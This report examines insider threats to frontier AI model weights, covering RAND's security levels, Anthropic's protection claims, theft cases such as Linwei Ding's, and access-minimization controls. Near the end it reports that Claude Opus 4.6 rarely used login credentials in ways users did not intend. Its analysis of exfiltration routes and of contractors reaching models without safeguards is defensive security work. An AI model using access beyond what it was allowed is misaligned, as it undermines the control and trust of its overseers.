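# Insider threats in frontier AI developers' claims to protect model weights

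## Model weights, insiders and what a protection claim says

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Producing them takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, but anyone who obtains a copy can run the model at modest cost. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have published policies that set security requirements based on which kinds of attacker they want to keep from the weights. A developer's statement that it meets such a requirement is a weight-protection claim. Employees and contractors are a difficult case because some of them need access to the weights to do their work.

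### What a thief gains from a copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, explains why weights deserve more protection than most other parts of an AI system. Weights are the end product of all the expensive steps in making a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, but RAND estimated that this costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

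Most of a developer's safeguards are outside the weights. When someone sends a dangerous question to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, separate classifier models read the question and the answer and can block the exchange, and slower systems review the traffic afterwards. These safeguards run on infrastructure that the developer controls or supervises. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that thieves who ran the model on their own machines would bypass them and could query the model as often as they liked. A stolen copy would keep some safeguards, because developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Further training can remove these refusals, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) treats this as probably easy to do.

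A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model weights. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The size of the weights gives the defender one advantage. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so moving them takes time and leaves traces. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but not the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) draws a similar contrast between weights and a developer's techniques and design know-how, which exist in code, documents and people's heads and which a brief conversation can sometimes reveal. A weight-protection claim therefore covers a specific digital object, not what an employee remembers and takes to the next job.

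### How an insider differs from a hacker

An insider is a person with authorized access to a developer's systems or premises. Policies differ on whether contractors and the staff of partner companies count as insiders.

An insider can skip stages of a theft that an outside hacker has to complete. Anthropic lists six routes of attack. Four are mainly ways of getting in: compromising an employee's device, tampering with a supplier's software, attacking an office or coercing its staff, and breaking into cloud systems. The other two are privilege escalation, in which someone with legitimate but limited access widens it, and exfiltration, which means carrying the data out. A hacker has to get in before attempting either. An ordinary employee is already in but still has to widen their access. An employee whose job involves loading the weights only has to get them out, and does so from a valid account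 whose logins look normal.

Insiders also know the defenses. They can learn which alerts the security team ignores and which teams are exempt from a rule. Such exemptions are common. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. RAND recommends giving outside testers employee credentials, the system design and the code so that they can simulate a serious attacker. A well-placed employee starts with roughly the same access.

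Insiders also have the trust of their colleagues, who answer their questions and approve their requests, usually for good reason. A company that treated every request as suspect would get little research done.

The distinction between insiders and outsiders is less clear than this suggests. A hacker can use a stolen password to log in as an employee, and a government can recruit, coerce or plant a member of staff. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them, and that a large part of insider risk comes from people who make mistakes but mean no harm.

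It is harder to say how large the insider risk is for AI developers in particular. RAND interviewed 32 experts and reports an emerging consensus that insiders are a significant source of risk. But only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats, and opinions varied widely on the feasibility of bribery, extortion and planted candidates. We should probably read the consensus as informed judgment about where to focus effort rather than as a measurement.

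### The parts of a claim

A weight-protection claim has five parts. The asset is what the developer protects. The scope is the set of attackers the claim covers. The premises are the statements the claim depends on, such as "no one person can copy the weights alone". The evidence is what supports the premises, such as test results or an auditor's findings. The conclusion is that attackers in scope are unlikely to succeed. A claim with these parts resembles a safety case, the structured argument engineers in other industries write to show that a system is safe enough to operate. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), safety case methods were an inspiration for how the company has assessed its safeguards since October 2024.

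Anthropic's May 2025 claim illustrates these parts. The asset is the model weights. The scope covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups, and "basic insiders", Anthropic's term for insiders without access to the systems that process weights. As evidence, Anthropic cites attack simulations, penetration tests, certifications and outside audits of its control design. It concludes that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

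Anthropic describes its controls but doesn't fully state the premises behind them, so readers have to reconstruct those premises. Its rule that a second person must approve access to the weights suggests the premise that no single account is enough to reach them. But the company wrote only that the rule makes the compromise of any one account "less likely" to expose the weights. There is a reasonable motive for some of this vagueness, since a detailed account of the defenses would help an attacker. The vagueness still leaves outsiders with a full statement of the conclusion and scope, but only an outline of the premises that connect them to the controls.

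The phrase "highly protected" is also imprecise, and Anthropic attached no probability to it. The policy instead required a threat model, controls in line with recognized security frameworks, plans for audits, and documentation of how models running on partners' systems would meet the same criteria. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard.

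### What happens when a group leaves the scope

Suppose a developer claims that "the weights are highly protected against groups A to F". Group F is the employees who have access to the weights, and "highly protected" means that each group has less than a 1 percent chance of stealing them in a given year. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1% |
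| B | 0.2% |
| C | 0.3% |
| D | 0.1% |
| E | 0.5% |
| F (employees with access) | 4% |

The claim is false, because F is over the limit. If the developer removes F from the list, the claim becomes true, even though no lock, log or permission has changed. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one of them, including F, steals the weights is about 5.1 percent both before and after the edit. For the five groups still in scope, the chance is about 1.2 percent.

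The result does not depend on these numbers. A claim of this kind has the form "for every group in scope, theft is unlikely". Protection against groups A to F implies protection against A to E, but not the reverse. Removing a group from scope can therefore make a false claim true, but it cannot make a true claim false.

A developer can have legitimate reasons to exclude a group from its protection claim. If it cannot stop F, leaving F out is more honest than claiming protection it lacks, and there may be good grounds for thinking that theft by F would add little to the overall danger. The excluded employees also still face whatever controls exist. But the developer no longer claims anything about how well those controls work against them, so the reasons for the exclusion need as much scrutiny as the controls.

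### The RAND security levels

RAND proposed a common scale for such claims, from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). Its researchers sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and asked experts how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters became realistic. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

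| Level | Attackers it should stop | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "Amateur attempts" | Absent from the definition; the developer trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company systems |
| SL2 | Most "professional opportunistic efforts" | Outside the threat model, though "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level" |
| SL3 | "Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Part of the definition, with "disgruntled employees" as an example; background checks and an insider threat program |
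| SL4 | Most "standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | A more advanced insider program, with occasional integrity tests; no one or two people can physically reach the weights without further approval |
| SL5 | Most "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" | Supervised access for everyone; even people with approved access should be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room |

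Insiders first appear on the scale at SL3, which also covers criminal hackers. RAND grouped them because defending against each costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer could therefore have most of the SL3 measures against outsiders in place and far fewer of those against its own staff. "SL3 except for insiders" would describe that position accurately, but the scale has no name for it.

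The levels are also less exact than their numbering suggests. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They reflect expert estimates of what would probably suffice, and the experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about the higher levels. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable with existing technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls for facilities, hardware and workforce, intended to achieve that level by 2028 or 2029.

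### Capability thresholds and the ASL-3 Security Standard

The RAND scale does not specify which level a given model needs. Anthropic decided how much security its models needed under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. Version 2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, tied security to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, fixed in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, with separate standards for deployment (how people may use the model) and security (protection of the weights). The baseline, ASL-2, was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers.

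Under version 2.2, two thresholds called for the ASL-3 Security Standard. A model would cross the first, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the second, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. More demanding thresholds pointed to ASL-4, which would protect against theft by states.

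For weapons risks, Anthropic chose which attackers to defend against based on who would gain most from the model. A model at CBRN-3 adds a great deal to the abilities of a small group without expertise, but much less to those of a state with its own weapons scientists. Anthropic therefore left out of scope state programs that specifically target the company, because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning applies poorly to employees, because an employee who copies the weights can pass them to anyone.

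Under the policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. It applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out.

Anthropic had committed to restrict deployment and further scaling of its models if it did not meet the standard. It could use interim measures that gave equal assurance, and if those failed it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater ability. A longer list of attackers in scope made the standard harder to meet, so the list helped determine whether the company could release a model and train the next one.

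Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. It now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has in place. For future models, it asks what argument a developer should make about risk and which actors that argument should address. The argument's scope and premises are now even more important, because a fixed list of controls no longer supports them.

Firewalls and passwords do little to support a claim that covers people with authorized access, so such a claim has to rest on other controls. Anthropic included three relevant controls in its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, and RAND recommends versions of all three at SL3. Access minimization means giving as few people as possible access to the weights, with as little time and as few permissions as possible. Multi-party authorization requires at least one other person to approve a sensitive action. Monitoring means recording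 and reviewing what people do with the weights, so that the developer can detect a theft in time to stop it.

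## Recorded cases of misuse by AI company staff and contractors

No employee of a frontier developer is publicly known to have stolen model weights. The recorded cases involve chip documentation, source code, private meetings and unauthorized use of a model. They are still some of the best available evidence of how people misuse legitimate access to an AI company and how companies find out.

| Person | Taken or reached | Weights | Legal outcome so far |
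|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, software engineer at Google | Documents on chips and data-center software | None among the trade secrets | Guilty of trade secret theft; appealing |
| Xuechen Li, engineer at xAI | Allegedly, source code and other confidential files | None reported | Temporary restraining order in a civil suit |
| Product engineer at OpenAI | Allegedly, talk in an executive conference room | OpenAI saw no sign of access | Criminal charges; pleaded not guilty |
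| Contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | None taken, according to Anthropic | No charges reported |

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that coordinates it and the models it supports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*). He began uploading Google's documents to a personal account in May 2022. That month he also spoke with the chairman of a Beijing start-up, which in June offered to make him chief technology officer.

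According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own Google Drive. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed details such as the author and source folder, which the company's upload filter used to identify sensitive files. Google logged this activity, but its logs take in about three trillion data points on employee activity every day, and its upload and download tracker records another six million events. By December 2023, Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets.

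Google came close to catching Ding in December. Its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about other employees, and suspected that he was planning to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator called him by video on December 8. Ding, who was in China, said that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Meanwhile, an intern was swiping Ding's badge at his office in California. His laptop's network address showed that he was abroad, but nobody at Google compared it with the badge records. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring office attendance.

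Ding then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He did this less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, so it was after the investigator's call.

*Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reports that three days after the engineer resigned, Google learned from an outsider that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. Google's security team suspended his network access within about an hour of the tip. The next morning he still got into the building on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before the company locked it remotely. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload.

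Prosecutors initially charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, then expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that he would, and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found insufficient evidence of this. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets.

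On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, but reports differ on the amount. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

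The courts have found that Ding committed theft but not espionage, and the case is not an example of a government recruiting an insider. They also have not found that anyone else received the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the files or even opened them after uploading them to his personal account. An expert witness for the defense thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

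The trade secrets covered Google's custom chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but not model weights. Ding's method would not have worked on weights. Fourteen thousand pages of notes and screenshots probably come to a few gigabytes at most, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model's weights. A cap on large data transfers might stop someone copying weights, but it would probably not have stopped him. The lapses around him are more relevant to weight protection. An investigator accepted a suspect's word, and nobody cross-checked two contradictory records.

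### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI sued him in federal court in August 2025. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, the company alleged that he had access to and responsibility for parts of its entire technology stack, and that he uploaded proprietary data to personal storage on July 25, three days before he resigned. xAI asked the court to bar him from working at OpenAI during the case. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports an accusation that he took the "entire code base".

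Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order against Li on September 2, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for forensic examination and return xAI's confidential information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held any of that information. The judge found the evidence sufficient for temporary relief, which requires much less than proving theft at trial, and Li's lawyer had already conceded that some order would issue. The lawyer worried that complying might incriminate Li in a possible criminal case, and the judge allowed him to object on that ground.

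xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code. Lin dismissed it in February 2026. She concluded that even if the employees' alleged thefts were significant, xAI had sued the wrong party, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* explains. xAI then amended the suit to focus on Li's recruitment. Lin dismissed it for good on June 15, 2026, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against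 OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets, as Konduparty (2026) reported.

The two dismissals and the restraining order did not settle what Li took. The reported accusations concern code and technical information rather than weights. But if xAI's description of his job is right, Li may well have had access to weights too. A start-up with 20 engineers can hardly avoid giving each of them broad access, and some will keep it as the company grows.

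### The recording device at OpenAI

Federal authorities arrested an engineer from OpenAI's product team in October 2026. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, prosecutors allege that he wrapped a recording device in toilet paper and hid it behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...*, published that month. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng, and no court has tested the charges.

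If the charges are true, the engineer exploited his access to the building. A recorder can pick up a research idea, a product plan or perhaps a spoken password, but not model weights. Tight limits on who can load the weights would not have stopped him. The case is relevant to weight-protection claims mainly as a reminder that an employee without access to weights may still be willing to spy on the company.

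### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors, supplied by outside vendors to rate and correct models' answers (data labelling), had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the details. The access was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons.

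Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. An API key lets its holder use a model without having a copy of it, so the developer can cut off the holder at any time. For those two weeks, though, the contractors could use a very capable model that lacked an important safeguard, which is part of what a weight thief wants.

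A separate account may describe the same event. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* refers to a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through access given to a third-party contractor. It places this on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its limited release of the model. The model, the month and the contractor route all match, and about two weeks of access starting at the launch could easily have ended with a tip later in April. However, the Risk Report, as summarized by The Next Web, describes contractors using the key themselves, not a group that got in through a contractor's access. Neither account links the two, but they are probably one incident and should not be counted as two without better evidence.

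The same Risk Report disclosed a larger lapse on the platforms these contractors used. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic there. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. They had been vetted by the vendors rather than by Anthropic, and many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flagged traffic, so reviewers never saw any of it.

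Anthropic later had a model search every message that people had sent in the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search is fairly reassuring about what these people did with the models. However, Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, which raises some doubt about how well the company understood its own access arrangements.

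Staff can also expose secrets by accident. Attack Surface AI lists two such incidents at Anthropic in March 2026: a misconfigured content system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company mistakenly published the source code of its Claude Code application. Neither incident was misuse, and neither exposed model weights.

### Why the lack of a known weight theft is weak evidence

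RAND counted leaks of Meta and Mistral models, but none is known to be a theft by a developer's own employee. This is only limited reassurance, because very few companies have held frontier weights, and only for a few years.

A record this short can establish little about how often insiders steal weights, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that six developers have each held valuable weights for four years, for a total of 24 developer-years, and that the public would have learned of every theft. Suppose also that each year at each developer is independent and equally risky. If the chance of an insider theft were 12 percent a year at each developer, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no thefts in that time (0.88^24 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a record with no thefts therefore rules out only annual rates above roughly 12 percent.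 If the public learns of only half of all thefts, that limit rises to about 23 percent. Showing that the annual chance is below 1 percent would take about 300 developer-years without a theft, even if every theft became public.

Outside tips exposed both Ding and the contractors at Anthropic's vendors. Google's own inquiry had already cleared Ding, who had stood on a stage in Beijing in front of a slide about the computing platform he had developed at Google. Someone who copied files and kept quiet might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so the known cases are likely to overrepresent careless people. After finding the gap in its classifiers, Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

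The known cases are also limited to those that someone made public. Outsiders know about Ding and the OpenAI engineer because prosecutors brought charges, and about Li because his former employer sued. A company that discovers a theft has no general duty to announce it and has commercial reasons not to. Anthropic published its account of the contractors about four months after the tip. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing much that it did not have to, and presumes that it did not leave out the worst.

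The clean record lets us be fairly confident that employees rarely steal weights and post them online. If they did so often, other people would find and test the files, and the developer would struggle to keep the thefts quiet. We can't be as confident that employees rarely sell a copy to a single buyer, or that governments rarely run stolen models in private, because everyone involved would have a reason to keep the theft secret.

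## Limiting who can reach the weights

Access minimization, which limits who can reach the weights and for how long, supports a premise such as "only 20 people could take a full copy of the weights". It is appealing because it stops employees without access from copying the weights whatever their motives, so no one has to judge their character.

### Finding and cutting the copies

A developer has to start by listing every copy of the weights, because a thief needs only the least protected one. This is difficult because engineers save a model many times during training, then make further copies to test it, adapt it and serve it to customers. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, use by customers over the internet, and operation by another organization on its own premises. At SL2, it allows for the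 possibility that researchers have made copies nobody tracks. The developer must either block such copying or regularly search its network for untracked copies.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives a sense of how widely a single model can spread. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also had models for national security customers on Amazon's classified clouds. The report's inventory shows where customers can use each type of model, but not how many copies of the weights exist.

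A list of people who can reach the weights has to include those who control the systems involved, such as administrators, as well as those with permission to open the files. Developers encrypt stored weights, but a machine normally has to decrypt them to run the model. An engineer who can change the code on that machine may be able to reach the weights without ever having permission to open the file, and an administrator may be able to reach them by granting themselves new permissions. RAND therefore treats three things as sensitive: direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security.

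The developer can then reduce the number of copies. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps with one copy each for training, research and production. The machines that hold these copies should not be used for less secure work, and researchers should not be able to make more copies. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it restricted where weights could be stored. By February 2026, it had technical controls to stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

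### Roles and expiring grants

Least privilege is the rule that people get only the permissions their jobs require. RAND's most basic version, at SL1, sorts staff into a few roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. In October 2024, Anthropic planned a finer system for ASL-3, with several clearance levels, separate permissions for each role, and compartments to limit the damage from any one attack or dishonest employee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, in which people should likewise have access only if they need it, and only for as long as they need it.

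Role-based access limits insiders less when the developer defines roles broadly. If 150 people share the role "research engineer" and ten of them need the weights, all 150 get access. RAND's SL2 allows access for "the full relevant development team", which at a large developer could mean hundreds of people. People also accumulate permissions as they change teams, so RAND recommends that the security team frequently remove those they no longer need.

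Expiring grants limit how long each person can reach the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access limited to the permissions needed. By May 2025, permission to reach the weights expired automatically, and each request needed a second person's approval. In February 2026, Anthropic added that users of privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour, and that only approved company devices could connect to systems containing weights.

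Making access expire protects the weights better against intruders than against employees. An employee who needs the weights for five hours a week has access for about 3 percent of the week, so an intruder who takes over the account at a random moment usually can't reach the weights. The employee can choose when to request access and can log in again with their own security key.

A developer can count the people who have access to the weights now or the people who could request it. It might truthfully report 20 for the first group and 200 for the second. The larger number is the relevant one for a claim about insiders. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, for example, includes anyone who can request time-limited access.

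### Tools that keep the raw weights out of reach

Much of the work on a model doesn't require access to its raw weights. An engineer testing how well it answers questions, for example, needs only the answers. To limit how many people can reach the weights on their own, Shah and colleagues propose building interfaces for standard machine-learning work and hardening them against attack. Anthropic's October 2024 plan similarly promised researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". Anthropic did not mention such tools when it described its security measures in May 2025, but it listed only a selection from more than 100 new controls.

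RAND offers three designs for SL3 and recommends that every route to every copy of the weights use at least one of them, or another design that the security team approves.

Reviewed interfaces limit staff to operations that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, RAND suggests two operations. One runs data forward through the model and returns the final layer's output. The other sends gradients, which show how to reduce the model's errors, backward from the final layer and returns the gradients at the input.

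Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. A script can extract all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns just one. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with any loss function they like. A loss function is the formula used to score a model's errors in training, and an engineer could write one that returns part of the weights instead of a score.

Output-limited servers hold the weights and let researchers run any code they like, but allow only a small amount of data to leave. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, one researcher would need about 83 years to smuggle out a full copy. Fifty researchers pooling their quotas would need about 20 months, so RAND also wants a hard limit on the number of accounts.

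An isolated network has no outside connections, and nobody may carry a storage device into or out of the room where engineers use it. This gives researchers the most freedom, but it is expensive and hard to scale, and it depends on the guards finding every hidden device.

RAND would cap output-limited access at 100 people, isolated access at 50, and the ability to copy the weights at 20. It does not explain how it chose these numbers, and its experts disagreed sharply. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. That seems right to me only for work that can be done through an interface, which excludes some important research.

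### Why research work resists restriction

The people who train, run and study the models have the best case for close access. Training engineers have to save the weights, reload them when hardware fails, and inspect runs that go wrong. Inference engineers, who make a finished model run quickly and cheaply, split its weights across chips and compress them. Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its outputs by examining its internal workings and sometimes altering the weights to see what changes. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, give full access to the weights and so fit none of its three designs.

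Someone has to rebuild those tools. Until then, the developer must either slow the research or grant exceptions.

Waiting for access is probably the smaller part of what a developer loses by restricting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people each make two requests a week and wait 15 minutes for each. Together they lose 100 hours a week, roughly the working time of two or three employees, which a large company can absorb. The greater loss, which is much harder to measure, probably comes from experiments that a restricted tool can't run or that researchers never try because getting permission is a nuisance.

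In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND expects the strictest security levels to disrupt work less when they protect weights than when they protect know-how, because a developer can guard weights without restricting everyday conversation among its staff.

Anthropic's plans for isolated networks show that their effect on productivity is still uncertain. In the May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test the effect on productivity, but it published no figures. It had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to deploy isolated systems for inference "in the near future". Inference is probably easier to isolate, because serving a finished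 model involves much the same work all day, while research keeps changing.

### How much a smaller headcount helps

The risk of an attempted theft grows with the number of people who can reach the weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people have access and each has a 0.1 percent chance of attempting to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that none of them tries is (0.999)^200, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 18 percent. With 20 people, it is about 2 percent.

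| People with access | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | RAND's SL3 cap at this number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | Making copies of the weights |
| 50 | 4.9% | Isolated network |
| 100 | 9.5% | Output-limited server |
| 200 | 18.1% | None |

These are the chances that someone attempts a theft, not that the theft succeeds. Someone who tries to take the weights through an output-limited server is much less dangerous than someone who can make copies at will. The calculation also assumes that people act independently and all carry the same risk, and neither assumption is likely to hold.

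Attempts are not independent when something affects many employees at once, such as layoffs or a bitter dispute over the company's direction. Suppose a crisis occurs in one year in ten, and each person's chance of an attempt is 0.55 percent in a crisis year and 0.05 percent in other years. The average is still 0.1 percent. With 200 people, the chance of at least one attempt in a year falls from 18 to 15 percent, because attempts now cluster in the crisis years. But the chance that two or more people make an attempt in the same year doubles, from 1.7 to 3.4 percent. That increase matters for any control that relies on a colleague to stop a thief.

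People don't all pose the same risk, and a developer usually decides who keeps access by job rather than by trustworthiness. Suppose that 10 of the 200 people with access each have a 1 percent chance of making an attempt and together account for half of all expected attempts. If the developer reduces the group to 20 people and all 10 remain, the chance of at least one attempt is still about 10 percent. If none of the 10 remains, it falls to about 1 percent. The calculation leaves out that a smaller group is also easier to vet and watch.

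Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 may raise the risk that each remaining person makes an attempt. RAND notes that people who recruit insiders often begin by identifying vulnerable individuals with access, and a recruiter can now concentrate on 20 people instead of 200. In the extreme case, each person's chance of an attempt rises tenfold to 1 percent, and the chance of at least one attempt returns to about 18 percent. I doubt that the effect is usually so large, since an employee acting on a private grievance doesn't care how many colleagues have access. But limiting access probably protects better against such employees than against a determined recruiter.

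### The evidence an outsider would need

To check a premise like "only 20 people could take a full copy", a reader needs to know how many people have access, what counts as access, and how many exceptions the developer has made.

The count should include everyone who has access to the weights or can request it, administrators who could grant themselves access, and AI agents that work with employees' permissions. A count of people alone would miss any agent that could reach the weights. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security the idea of treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, and some evidence supports this. In February 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and reported that the model had, in very rare cases, used login credentials in ways the user did not intend. That report did not involve weights.

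Anthropic separates basic from sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", so who falls into each group depends on how that phrase is defined. On a narrow reading, these systems are only the machines on which a user could read the raw weights. A broader reading includes any cluster where a user can run code alongside the weights. The broadest includes every system that runs the model, so every employee who asks Claude a question has access. At the same company, the number of people with access might be 20, 200 or the entire staff, depending on the reading.

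Exemptions can make an accurate count misleading. If the official list has 20 names but an exemption from the usual tools lets a team of 30 others reach the weights, 50 people have access. A reader would need to know how many exemptions exist, how long they last and whether any of them gives access to the weights.

Anthropic's October 2024 plan, the security section of its May 2025 report and the weight-security appendix of its February 2026 report contain no count of people with access to model weights. Anthropic did disclose in May 2025 that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, but that figure doesn't measure how many people can reach the weights. The May 2025 and February 2026 documents both use the phrase "systems that process model weights" without defining it. In May 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions and wanted better metrics on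 how promptly it resolved them. It evidently tracked them to some degree, but it did not say how many there were.

Google DeepMind's researchers state the goal of limiting unilateral access but don't attach a number to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap in one developer's framework. The developer had promised "strong access controls" for its models' parameters, but the reviewers judged that its containment thresholds were not quantitative.

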